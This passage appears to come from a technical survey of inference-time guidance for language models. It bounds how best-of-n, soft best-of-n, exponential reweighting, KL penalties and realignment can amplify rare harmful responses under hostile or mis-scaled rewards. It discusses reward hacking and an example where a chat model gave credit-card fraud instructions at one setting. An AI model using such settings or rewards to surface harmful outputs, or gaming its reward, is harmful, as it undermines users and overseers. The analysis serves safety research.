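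The formula is also easy to misapply to a yes-or-no measure of harm. If c is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation at p = 1 in 10,000 is 0.01. Using this as σ would give a false limit of about 0.025 on the guided risk, since decoder C reaches 0.418 at the same KL divergence. The smallest σ that meets the condition is about 0.23, which gives a limit of 0.59, the same as the sharper version of Pinsker's inequality.

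The condition is also hard to check because it concerns the most harmful responses the base model can produce, and a developer who samples a few thousand responses may never see one. Mroueh notes that most reward models can output arbitrarily large scores, so the design of the scoring model doesn't guarantee light tails either. A small group of very harmful responses, such as working instructions for a weapon, is what safety analysis most needs to cover and is also most likely to break the assumption.

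### The case for KL divergence

Cohen and colleagues criticize KL divergence but still defend it, because making a rare event common requires a large divergence. Raising an event's probability from p to 1 requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p), or 9.2 nats in the running example. Any finite KL divergence also keeps an event's probability at zero if it is zero under the base model, while total variation has neither property.

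The KL divergence needed to make an event certain rises only slowly as the event gets rarer, by 6.9 nats for an event a thousand times rarer. A decoder can also make an event much more likely without making it certain. C's divergence is 3.17 nats, about a third of what certain harm would require, and it gives harmful responses 42% of the time. Even if the only harmful response were the earlier 200-token example with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, the KL limit would still allow a guided risk of about 0.28%.

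Cohen and colleagues tested how well a KL budget works in practice. They trained a system to play a teacher in written conversations, using the open model Mixtral as both the base model and the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the reward. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing either, and its empty replies scored a neutral 0.5. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

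The trained teachers used most of their divergence budget early in the conversation. Once both sides had fallen silent a few times, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. Lengthening the conversation with the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token but did not make the silences less frequent. The behaviour was unhelpful rather than dangerous, but a reward could lead a model into a harmful pattern in the same way if the base model tends to continue the pattern once it has begun.

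The other main defence of KL divergence is that it tracks how much of the base model's ability survives. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this as KL divergence's usual role in alignment research. The best evidence comes from training. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot, and 96% in a simpler experiment with images. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

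Both studies measured KL(b ‖ g), which averages over the base model's responses instead of the guided decoder's. That direction suits a study of forgetting because it increases when the new model stops giving answers that the old one gave. It is a poor guide to rare harm because, by the two-label argument, a value of 0.1 nats allows a guided risk of nearly 10% no matter how small the base risk is. The relationship also may not carry over to decoding, because training changes the model's weights and guidance does not.

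The choice of prompts on which researchers measure the divergence also matters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old model on a new task protects earlier abilities only if the two tasks involve similar data. By the same reasoning, a small divergence on everyday prompts is weak evidence about hostile ones. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the KL limit also holds for averages over many cases, but it then limits only the average risk. With an average of 0.01 nats, one prompt in a thousand could have a divergence of 10 nats if the others had none. On that prompt, a harmful response with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 could become certain.

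Limiting KL divergence is enough to control average quality, or the average of a cost known to have light tails. A very tight limit can also control rare harm. If p is 1 in 10,000, a limit of 0.0014 nats keeps the guided risk to 1 in 1,000. But that leaves little room for guidance, since decoder A's harmless shift from refusals to helpful answers produced a divergence of 0.116 nats.

A larger KL divergence can still give useful protection if the decoder's probability ratios are fairly even. Vyas and colleagues allow KL divergence as an alternative to the maximum ratio in their copyright condition, and they prove a limit for the case where the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average. If it exceeds (1 + ε) times the average in at most a fraction δ of the decoder's responses, then

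q ≤ exp((1 + ε) · KL) · p + δ.

With a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the limit is about 0.013, far lower than 0.42. Decoder C fails the condition because the logarithm of its ratio is more than twice the average in 42% of its responses. Best-of-64 meets the condition with δ = 0 and ε of about 0.31, because its ratio never exceeds 64. With these values, the formula again gives a limit of 0.0064.

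## Best-of-n and other ways of choosing among sampled responses

Best-of-64 can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it is under the base model, because it draws only 64 responses. More generally, any decoder that samples n responses from the base model and returns one of them can increase a response's probability by at most a factor of n, whatever the reward.

### The best-of-n distribution

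Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution of best-of-n, assuming that the base model has finitely many possible responses and that no two get the same reward. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is b(y), the base model's probability of y.

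All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The decoder returns y when the first of these happens without the second, so

g(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

In the earlier toy example, the base model gave a helpful answer with probability 0.70, a refusal with probability 0.2999 and a harmful answer with probability 0.0001. If the reward ranks the harmful answer first, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.9999, so best-of-64 returns the harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or 0.00638. If the reward ranks the refusal first and the harmful answer second, F is 0.7001 and F⁻ is 0.70, and the probability falls to about one in a trillion.

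Most long responses are individually very unlikely. For such a response, the ratio of its best-of-n probability to its base-model probability, g(y)/b(y), is close to n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the share of base-model responses that score lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states this form for continuous rewards. With n = 64, the ratio is 64 at the very top of the reward ranking, 34 at the 99th percentile and 1 at about the 94th, so best-of-64 makes a response more likely only if it outscores about 94% of what the base model writes. A reward that gives harmful responses mediocre scores makes them much rarer, even if nobody trained it to recognise harm.

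### Distance from the base model and win rate

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.17 nats for n = 64. Papers on alignment often give this formula as the exact value. In Beirami and colleagues' counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. It never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

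The formula overstates the divergence when the base model produces the same response more than once, because extra copies of the best response don't change which response is chosen. If no response has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-64 and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. The error is larger for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose even at n of about 20.

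They suggest that a guarantee on KL divergence could help compliance teams show that a deployed system stays near a safe base model. But decoder B in the earlier toy example made a harmful answer 64 times as likely at a KL divergence of only 0.020 nats, so a compliance team would learn more about rare harm from the number of draws.

The benefit of best-of-n is also limited. Its win rate is the probability that its answer scores higher than a single answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. The comparison uses n + 1 draws from the base model, n for best-of-n and one for the single answer. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower the win rate, and in the coin-flip example it never exceeds 75%.

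### A limit for any selection rule

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study how well samples from one distribution can imitate another. They define a selection rule as any method of picking one of n draws. The method may use all the draws and any amount of randomness. This definition covers choices made by a reward model, a majority vote, a human editor or an attacker's script.

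Whatever the rule, the returned response can be harmful only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. Each draw is safe with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Block and Polyanskiy prove the np form for every set S of responses by adding up the cases in which the rule picks draw 1, draw 2 and so on:

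g(S) = Σ P(draw j is in S and the rule picks draw j) ≤ Σ P(draw j is in S) = n · b(S).

Best-of-n sampling satisfies the K-fold limit with K = n. The fourth premise of the argument from closeness is that the real decoder stays as close to the base model as its analysis assumes. This is often hard to check, but for best-of-n an engineer can read n from the code.

When p is 1 in 10,000, the guided risk of a harmful response is at most 0.00638 with 64 draws, the worst case given earlier, and at most 0.0952 with 1,000 draws.

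An adversarial reward that ranks every harmful response above every safe one reaches the limit exactly, and an accidental error in a learned reward can have the same effect. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with one safe response and one rare unsafe response, in which the learned reward wrongly scores the unsafe one higher. Best-of-n then returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the samples. Because the base model seldom produces that response, testing the reward on ordinary samples would seldom reveal the error.

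| Draws | Highest possible win rate | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Highest possible guided risk, p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 0.0016 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 8.21 | 0.63 |

Going from 64 draws to 1,000 can add only about 1.4 percentage points to the win rate, but it makes the worst-case risk 15 times as large. But win rate is a coarse measure of benefit, and more draws help when good answers are rare. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) uses the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for the chance that best-of-n finds a correct answer, where p is now the probability that a single draw is correct. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, 59 draws have a 95% chance of including a correct solution. If the base probability of a harmful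 response is 1 in 10,000, the same 59 draws have only a 0.6% chance of including one.

Choosing among samples is therefore fairly safe when good answers are much more common than harmful ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that how likely best-of-n is to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. If the base model gives a harmful response 1 time in 10,000, best-of-n with a hostile reward needs about 6,900 draws to return one half the time. Latif and colleagues measured an average rate of 3.9% for the final OLMo model on harmful requests. At that rate, 18 draws are enough, and 64 draws return a harmful response 92% of the time.

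### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks each draw with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent procedure, which adds Gumbel noise scaled by β to every reward and returns the draw with the highest total. Both versions select from the n draws, so the limit of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ applies.

A softer choice can also have a lower limit. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the exact distribution, which we can write as a probability ratio:

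g(y)/b(y) = n · E[ e^(r(y)/β) / (e^(r(y)/β) + Σ e^(r(Yᵢ)/β)) ].

The sum runs over n − 1 other draws from the base model, and E averages over those draws. The fraction is the chance that the decoder picks y from a pool that contains it. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, each rival has at least e^(−R/β) times the weight of y, and so

g(y)/b(y) ≤ n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−R/β)).

Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the right-hand side. Their proof bounds the ratio for each response separately, so the right-hand side is also a risk multiplier K. With 64 draws and rewards between 0 and 1, K is 63.8 at β = 0.1, 45 at β = 0.2 and 6.7 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, K stays below e² (about 7.4) even with a million draws. With the running base risk of 1 in 10,000, 64 draws at β = 0.5 give a guided risk of at most 0.00067, about a tenth of the limit for best-of-64.

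This extra protection depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every score by 100 has the same effect as dividing β by 100. If someone else supplies the reward, the developer has to clip its scores to a fixed range. Otherwise, only the limit set by the number of draws remains.

Aminian and colleagues also tested the method on prompts from a dataset designed to expose safety weaknesses. A small OLMo model wrote the answers and another language model judged them. With a weak reward model, quality fell as the number of sampled answers grew, and the softer choice reduced this decline.

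*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also proves how quickly the sampler approaches the ideal exponentially reweighted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1,

KL(ideal ‖ sampler) ≤ (1/n) · sinh²(1/(2β)).

With 64 draws and β = 0.5, the bound is 0.022 nats. At β = 0.1 it is 86 nats, which is too large to be useful. When β is small, the ideal distribution puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and a sampler can return only responses it has drawn. If the base model gives the highest-scoring response a probability of one in a million, the sampler needs roughly a million draws to find it.

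*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that, for any number of draws, soft best-of-n is no further from the base model in KL divergence than the ideal distribution is. It also gives an upper bound on the sampler's divergence, which can be estimated by subtracting the entropy of the n selection probabilities from ln n for each pool of n draws, then averaging over many pools. This bound exceeds the ideal distribution's divergence by at most ln 2 and is never looser than the bound from Aminian and colleagues, which depends only on n and R/β. In tests on a model with eight possible outputs, the divergence was much larger when the reward favoured outputs rare under the base model, a difference the older bound cannot show.

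The sampler can be less safe than the ideal distribution even when its KL divergence from the base model is smaller. Suppose the base model gives an excellent answer with probability 0.001, a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and an ordinary answer otherwise, and that reward/β is 20 for the excellent answer, 10 for the harmful one and 0 for the ordinary one. The ideal distribution gives the excellent answer almost every time, and its guided risk is about 5 in a million, well below the base risk. Soft best-of-64 draws the excellent answer in only 6% of its pools. In the other pools, a harmful answer is nearly always chosen if one is drawn, so the guided risk is about 0.006. The sampler's KL divergence from the base model is 0.2 nats, against 6.9 for the ideal distribution, but it gives harmful answers more than a thousand times as often.

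### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n in which the number of responses is random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 to guarantee at least one response, samples that many responses, and returns the highest-scoring one. The average number of responses sampled is μ + 1.

To analyse it, they replace each reward with its percentile x among the base model's responses, from 0 to 1. These percentiles are uniformly distributed under the base model, with a density of 1 everywhere. Under best-of-Poisson, their published density is

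(μx + 1) · e^(μ(x − 1)).

Because the base density is 1, this expression is also the probability ratio for a response at percentile x. It is the best-of-n ratio, n · xⁿ⁻¹, averaged over the random n. It increases with x and reaches μ + 1 at the top of the ranking, so the risk multiplier K is μ + 1, the average number of draws, and q ≤ (μ + 1)p.

The exact worst case comes from the chance that every draw is safe. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over the random number of draws gives

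q ≤ 1 − (1 − p) · e^(−μp).

With μ = 63 and p at 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.00638, the same as for best-of-64 to three significant figures.

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-Poisson with the ideal reweighted distribution with the same average reward. When rewards are uniform, the two distributions' KL divergences from the base model differ by less than 0.007 nats for every μ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) stresses that the approximation assumes uniform rewards, and that best-of-n may not approximate the ideal distribution when n is finite.

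The assumption matters for safety. Best-of-Poisson uses only the ranking of the responses, so raising the top response's score from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change its chance of being chosen, but exponential reweighting of the raw scores would make it far more likely. Converting scores to percentiles first removes this difference but also changes the reward.

### What the limit assumes

The base risk p must describe the draws that the decoder actually makes. If the decoder samples at a higher temperature to get more varied candidates, or adds instructions to the prompt, p may differ from the rate that a safety team measured. The np limit holds even for correlated draws, as long as each one, taken alone, follows the base distribution. Only the slightly tighter limit, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, requires independence.

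Both limits apply to each prompt separately, so the average risk after selection depends on how base risk is spread across prompts. Suppose the average base risk over 1,000 prompts is 1%. If every prompt has a 1% risk, best-of-64 with a reward that favors harmful responses can raise the average to 47%. If ten prompts always get a harmful response and the rest never do, the average stays at 1% under any selection rule. The first case is the worst possible for a 1% average base risk, because guided risk rises more slowly as a prompt's base risk increases.

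The limits also apply only when a single answer is returned. An interface that displays all 64 candidates has a 0.64% chance of showing at least one harmful response, even if the reward is perfect. Someone who sends the same request 100 times to a best-of-64 decoder with a hostile reward has a 47% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses decoders that draw independent responses from the base model and score them. It leaves open whether similar performance guarantees hold when a decoder adapts its sampling to earlier results. Limits on harm depend on whether the decoder adapts the distribution it samples from or only when it stops.

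If a method changes the distribution it samples from, p, the base model's rate of harmful responses, no longer describes the candidates. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) runs best-of-n on responses from a search that can backtrack partway through a response. The limit is then n times the search's rate of harm. If the search makes harmful responses ten times as common as the base model does, choosing among 64 of its results can make them up to 640 times as common. A model that rewrites its draft after reading "this was too cautious" is also answering a different prompt, and the risk on that prompt could be far higher than p. Choosing among n candidates for each block of text raises the limit by a factor of n with every block.

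Sampling is easier to analyse when the number of draws can vary. Beirami and colleagues study a method called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a reward threshold. If a fraction w of the base model's responses reach it, each of those becomes 1/w times as likely and the rest are never returned. The method needs 1/w draws on average, so its risk multiplier again equals the average number of draws. With an average of 64 draws, its win rate is 99.2%, slightly above that of best-of-64, and its KL divergence is 4.16 nats, compared with at most 3.17 for best-of-64.

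Wald's identity extends this to other stopping rules. If the draws are independent and the decision to stop depends only on draws already made, the expected number of harmful draws is p times the expected number of draws, and the guided risk cannot exceed that product.

With retries, however, the reward determines how many draws the decoder makes. If the reward is hostile, the threshold could be one that only harmful responses reach. The decoder would then make 10,000 draws on average in the running example, and every answer it returned would be harmful. A fixed maximum of 64 attempts per request brings the limit back to 0.0064, whether the decoder abstains after the last attempt or returns one of the responses it has drawn. If the user can press "regenerate", each press allows another 64 attempts.

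## Exponential reweighting and the KL penalty

The limit for best-of-n comes from the number of draws. Exponential reweighting instead assigns a probability to every possible response, so its limit has to come from the reward and the strength β. If all rewards for a prompt lie within a range of width S, no response can become more than exp(S/β) times as likely as it was under the base model.

### Deriving the distribution

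The aim is to find the distribution g that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model b:

J(g) = Σ g(y) · r(y) − β · KL(g ‖ b).

Let Z be the base model's average of exp(r/β), and define a candidate solution g\*:

g\*(y) = b(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln(g\*(y)/b(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in J(g) leaves

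J(g) = β · ln Z − β · KL(g ‖ g\*).

Only the last term depends on g. It is zero when g equals g\* and negative otherwise, so g\* is the unique best distribution.

### The cap and the exact worst case

The probability ratio g\*(y)/b(y) is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r/β), it is at least exp(r_min/β). The ratio is therefore at most exp(r_max/β)/exp(r_min/β) = exp(S/β). This bound holds for any reward with span S, including an adversarial one.

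The exact worst case follows from the odds of harm, q/(1 − q). Reweighting multiplies the base odds by the average weight of the harmful responses divided by the average weight of the safe ones. That quotient is largest, at exp(S/β), when every harmful response gets the top score and every safe response gets the bottom score. The guided risk is then

q = p · exp(S/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(S/β)).

The table shows this worst case for S = 1 at two base risks, the running example's 1 in 10,000 and the 3.9% that Latif and colleagues measured for the final OLMo model on harmful requests.

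| β | exp(S/β) | Worst q, p = 1 in 10,000 | Worst q, p = 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.074% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.54% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% | over 99.99% |

Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the worst-case rate of the rarer harm from about one response in 200 to more than two in three. To keep that rate below 1 in 1,000, β must be at least 0.43 times the reward's span.

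A moderate cap still leaves room for useful guidance. At β = 0.25, guidance could raise the answer rate on a harmless question from 10% under the base model to as much as 86%. The cap at β = 0.24 is about 64, the same as for best-of-64.

### Why β means little on its own

As with soft best-of-n, only the ratio S/β matters, so a value of β that is safe with one reward model may be dangerous with another. Some papers also use β for the inverse quantity. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) reports β = 20 for rewards between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, that is β = 0.05, which allows reweighting by a factor of up to 485 million at each step of the model's reasoning.

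*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of deliberately changing the reward's scale. On a political question, the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values these answers at 1 and 2, respectively. With those values as rewards and β = 1, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, which triple the span between the rewards, it rises to 69% at the same β.

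They also prove that if all scores must lie between 0 and some bound B, the reward that serves a user best gives B to every response whose value to the user exceeds a threshold and 0 to every response below it. Rewards with this two-level shape also produce the worst case for safety. A well-meaning designer who follows the theorem will therefore use the full factor of exp(B/β), and a harmful response that the user's reward model wrongly places above the threshold will get the same boost as the good ones.

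### A penalty is a price

A KL penalty doesn't limit how far the decoder moves from the base model. It sets a price of β units of reward per nat, and the distance travelled depends on how much reward is on offer. A formula in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) makes this precise. It gives the KL divergence between the distributions that two rewards produce, and setting one of the rewards to zero gives the distance from the base model:

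KL(g\* ‖ b) = (1/β²) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(r) ds.

Here Var_s(r) is the variance of the reward when the decoder reweights by exp(s · r/β), where s runs from 0 (no guidance) to 1 (full guidance). A reward that gives every response the same score has no variance and leaves the base model's distribution unchanged, however small β is. If the rewards span a range of width S, the variance is at most S²/4, so the divergence is at most S²/(8β²), or 2 nats at S = 1 and β = 0.25.

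At that setting, a reward of 1 for half of the base model's responses and 0 for the rest produces a divergence of 0.60 nats. If the reward is 1 only for harmful responses with a total base probability of 1 in 10,000, the divergence is 0.016 nats, but those responses become 54 times as likely.

A KL limit fixes the maximum divergence instead of β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* states the problem this way, as maximising expected reward while keeping the divergence below a fixed number. The solution is again an exponentially reweighted distribution, but β now takes whatever value brings the divergence up to the limit. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the distribution unchanged, because β rises by the same factor.

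This protects against a badly scaled reward, but it is worse for rare harm. Suppose the KL limit is 0.60 nats and the reward again favours only the harmful responses. The decoder can use all 0.60 nats to make those responses more likely, so β falls to about 0.14 and the guided risk reaches 10%, compared with 0.54% when β is fixed at 0.25. The protection in the table comes from combining a bounded reward with a fixed β, and the KL term alone would not provide it.

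### Unbounded rewards and clipping

Without a bound on the reward, there is no cap on how much reweighting can amplify a harmful response. If a harmful response has base probability p and scores β · ln(1/p) more than every other response, the decoder produces it about half the time. At β = 0.25 and p = 1 in 10,000, a lead of 2.3 points is enough. Mroueh observed that most reward models can output arbitrarily large scores. If the scores also have heavy tails, Z can be infinite, in which case no optimal distribution exists.

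Clipping restores the cap. The decoder replaces any score above a fixed ceiling with the ceiling, and any score below a fixed floor with the floor, so S can't exceed the gap between them, whoever supplied the reward. But the decoder can no longer use the reward to distinguish between responses that score above the ceiling, or between those that score below the floor.

A service that adds several rewards together, or lets users set their own weights, has to clip the final total. If it clipped each part first and then multiplied one by a user's weight of 10, that part's span would become ten times as wide. The position of the clipping window affects usefulness but not safety. Reward scores have no natural zero, so every response to a prompt might score between 5 and 8, and a window from 0 to 1 would turn all of those scores into 1 and remove the guidance. Subtracting the prompt's average score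 before clipping avoids this.

Evidence from training supports bounded rewards. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the model's win rate, and that lowering the reward ceiling had a similar effect. The formula predicts this similarity because both changes reduce S/β. Smooth S-shaped limits worked better when the researchers centred the reward first. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking also occurred in decoding methods and that bounding the reward reduced it.

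### Sampling from the distribution

No decoder can compute Z for a real language model, so practical methods have to work around it. They differ in how closely they approximate the ideal distribution and in how the approximation error affects the cap.

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the reweighted distribution. The decoder samples a response from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), and tries again if it rejects it. (Many papers use the name for best-of-n, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns.) The average number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z. This is also the factor by which reweighting raises the probability of the top-scoring response, so the average number of draws again equals the risk multiplier. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) similarly puts the number of samples needed on the order of exp(R_max/β). With S = 1,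 the average is at most 55 draws at β = 0.25 and 22,026 at β = 0.1.

The decoder needs r_max in advance. If the true maximum is higher than the assumed one, the formula gives some responses an acceptance probability above 1. The version in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) truncates that probability to 1, which has the same effect as clipping the reward at the assumed maximum. Underestimating the maximum therefore makes the sampler follow the reward less closely but doesn't loosen the cap.

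Importance resampling from the base model is the same as soft best-of-n. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes it as an approximation to rejection sampling that runs in predictable time and can draw samples in parallel. The procedure's risk multiplier is at most the smaller of n and exp(S/β), so the approximation can only tighten the cap.

By the earlier bound, soft best-of-n would need about 55,000 draws to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 nats at β = 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1. That guarantee alone could still allow nearly 10% of responses to be harmful when the ideal distribution gives none.

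Sequential Monte Carlo builds N responses in parallel and directs effort to the promising ones before they are finished. At each step, the decoder extends every partial response, called a particle, with text from the base model and weights it by how much the extension raised its estimated final reward. It then draws N new particles from the weighted set, so that good ones are copied and poor ones disappear. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds a rejuvenation step that makes random changes to the particles to restore variety while preserving the target distribution.

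*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) analyses how accurate the intermediate estimates must be. A perfect estimate for an unfinished response equals the average of the estimates for its possible continuations, and the Bellman error measures how far the estimates depart from this rule. For a response of T steps, Zhu and Lu prove that a Bellman error of order 1/T is small enough to reduce the computation from exponential in T to polynomial.

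They measure the output's error in total variation, so an error of δ can add δ to the guided risk, however safe the base model is. The bound on running time for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo grows in proportion to 1/δ, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% would take about a hundred times as long. A variant that builds a single response and corrects it through repeated accept-or-reject steps needs only about twice as long for the same improvement, although its running time grows faster with T. Counting draws helps little here, because the decoder chooses among N particles at every step.

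### Drafts from a smaller model

Guided speculative inference, the method of Geuter and colleagues, saves time by having a small draft model write the candidates. At each reasoning step the draft model writes n versions, and the base model and the reward model evaluate them. Evaluating finished text takes the base model one pass, which is much faster than writing it. The decoder then picks a version with probability proportional to

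(b(y)/s(y)) · exp(r(y)/β),

where s(y) is the draft model's probability of writing y. The factor b(y)/s(y) corrects for the candidates having come from the wrong model. It can also catch errors in the reward. In one example the draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, and the reward model gave the step 0.998 out of 1. The base model considered the step about 24 million times less likely than the draft model did, so the combined score fell to 0.148 and the decoder rejected it.

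The decoder discards the chosen step if its combined score, r + β · ln(b/s), is below 0.5, and runs soft best-of-n on the base model instead. With a draft model of 1.7 billion parameters, a base model of 14 billion and n = 16, this method averaged 66.9% accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for soft best-of-n on the base model and 58.5% on the draft model. It completed 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-n on the base model.

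The correction is reliable only when n is large. With one candidate and no threshold, the output is the draft model's. With n candidates, the risk from an accepted draft is at most n times the draft model's risk, but the draft model's risk may be much higher than the base model's. The threshold helps less than it appears to. At β = 0.05, a step with a perfect reward passes even if the base model is 22,000 times less likely to write it than the draft model is. On one set of science questions, the draft model often wrote nonsense, including stray Chinese and Korean characters, and Geuter and colleagues report that several such steps passed.

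They do prove that the version without the threshold approaches the ideal distribution as n grows. In their illustration, with β = 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 2 between the base and draft models, 201 candidates bring the error below 0.1 nats. With β = 0.05, the value in their experiments, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁸ candidates, but they used at most 256. They advise against using the bound to choose settings because it may be far from tight.

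The proof assumes coverage, meaning that the draft model can write anything the base model can. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, relax this by drawing candidates from several draft models, which must cover the base model's responses together but not individually. Coverage ensures that good responses can be produced, but safety depends on the draft models rarely writing what the base model would avoid. Adding more draft models can make such responses more likely.

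### Changing the strength after training

Developers can also adjust β for a model that has already gone through training with a KL penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from a reference model b and an aligned model a, which they treat as the ideal solution for some β. The ratio a(y)/b(y) then already contains the factor exp(r(y)/β), so the decoder doesn't need the reward model. Raising the ratio to a power λ gives the distribution that training with β/λ would have produced:

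g(y) ∝ b(y) · (a(y)/b(y))^λ.

At λ = 0 this is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the aligned model. At λ = 2 the factor is squared, so in the running example a β of 0.25 becomes 0.125, the cap rises from 55 to 2,981, and the worst-case risk rises from 0.54% to 23%. At λ = 10, the highest setting in the summarisation tests, the cap would be about 2 × 10¹⁷.

In practice the decoder mixes the two models' scores for each token, which only approximates the formula and doubles the time and memory required. Liu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using another language model as the judge. The realigned models generally performed as well as models retrained at the corresponding strength, even for λ above 1. Some settings beat the original aligned model, which suggests that its KL penalty had been too strong.

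In one demonstration, increasing λ made Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, safer. When asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and warned against the idea at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its sentences were breaking down. Here the reference model was less safe than the trained one, and the training had favoured refusal. A negative λ would make the responses that training discouraged more likely. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same technique to image generators, and reports that values of λ above 1 made images less attractive and produced artefacts resembling reward hacking.

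Repeated training can have the same effect as a larger λ. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that k rounds at strength β have the same ideal solution as a single round at β/k. A cap of 55 per round therefore becomes about 163,000 after three rounds, measured from the original model. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference led to higher true reward than a single round, which the paper attributes to the training process rather than the ideal solution.

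The cap for a realigned model is exp(λS/β), but S may be unknown. Zephyr, for example, was trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model whose scores could be clipped. Where S is known, an operator can lower the cap by reducing λ. With S = 1, β = 0.25 and a base risk of 1 in 10,000, keeping the worst-case risk below 1 in 1,000 requires λ to be no higher than about 0.58, which is weaker guidance than the aligned model itself provides.

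## Guidance applied token by token or block by block

Exponential reweighting gives each finished response a single weight. A decoder that acts during generation reweights every token or block of tokens, so a 200-token response gets 200 weights if the decoder works token by token. When the scores used to set the weights are exact, most of the weights' effect cancels, and no response becomes more than exp(S/β) times as likely, where S is the range of the rewards. The effects can compound across the response instead of cancelling if the scores are wrong.

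### How controlled decoding works

In controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues train the prefix scorer to estimate a value, V, which is the average reward the base model would earn if it finished the response from this point. The decoder writes each token in four steps:

1. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The prefix scorer estimates V for the unfinished response with each of those tokens added.
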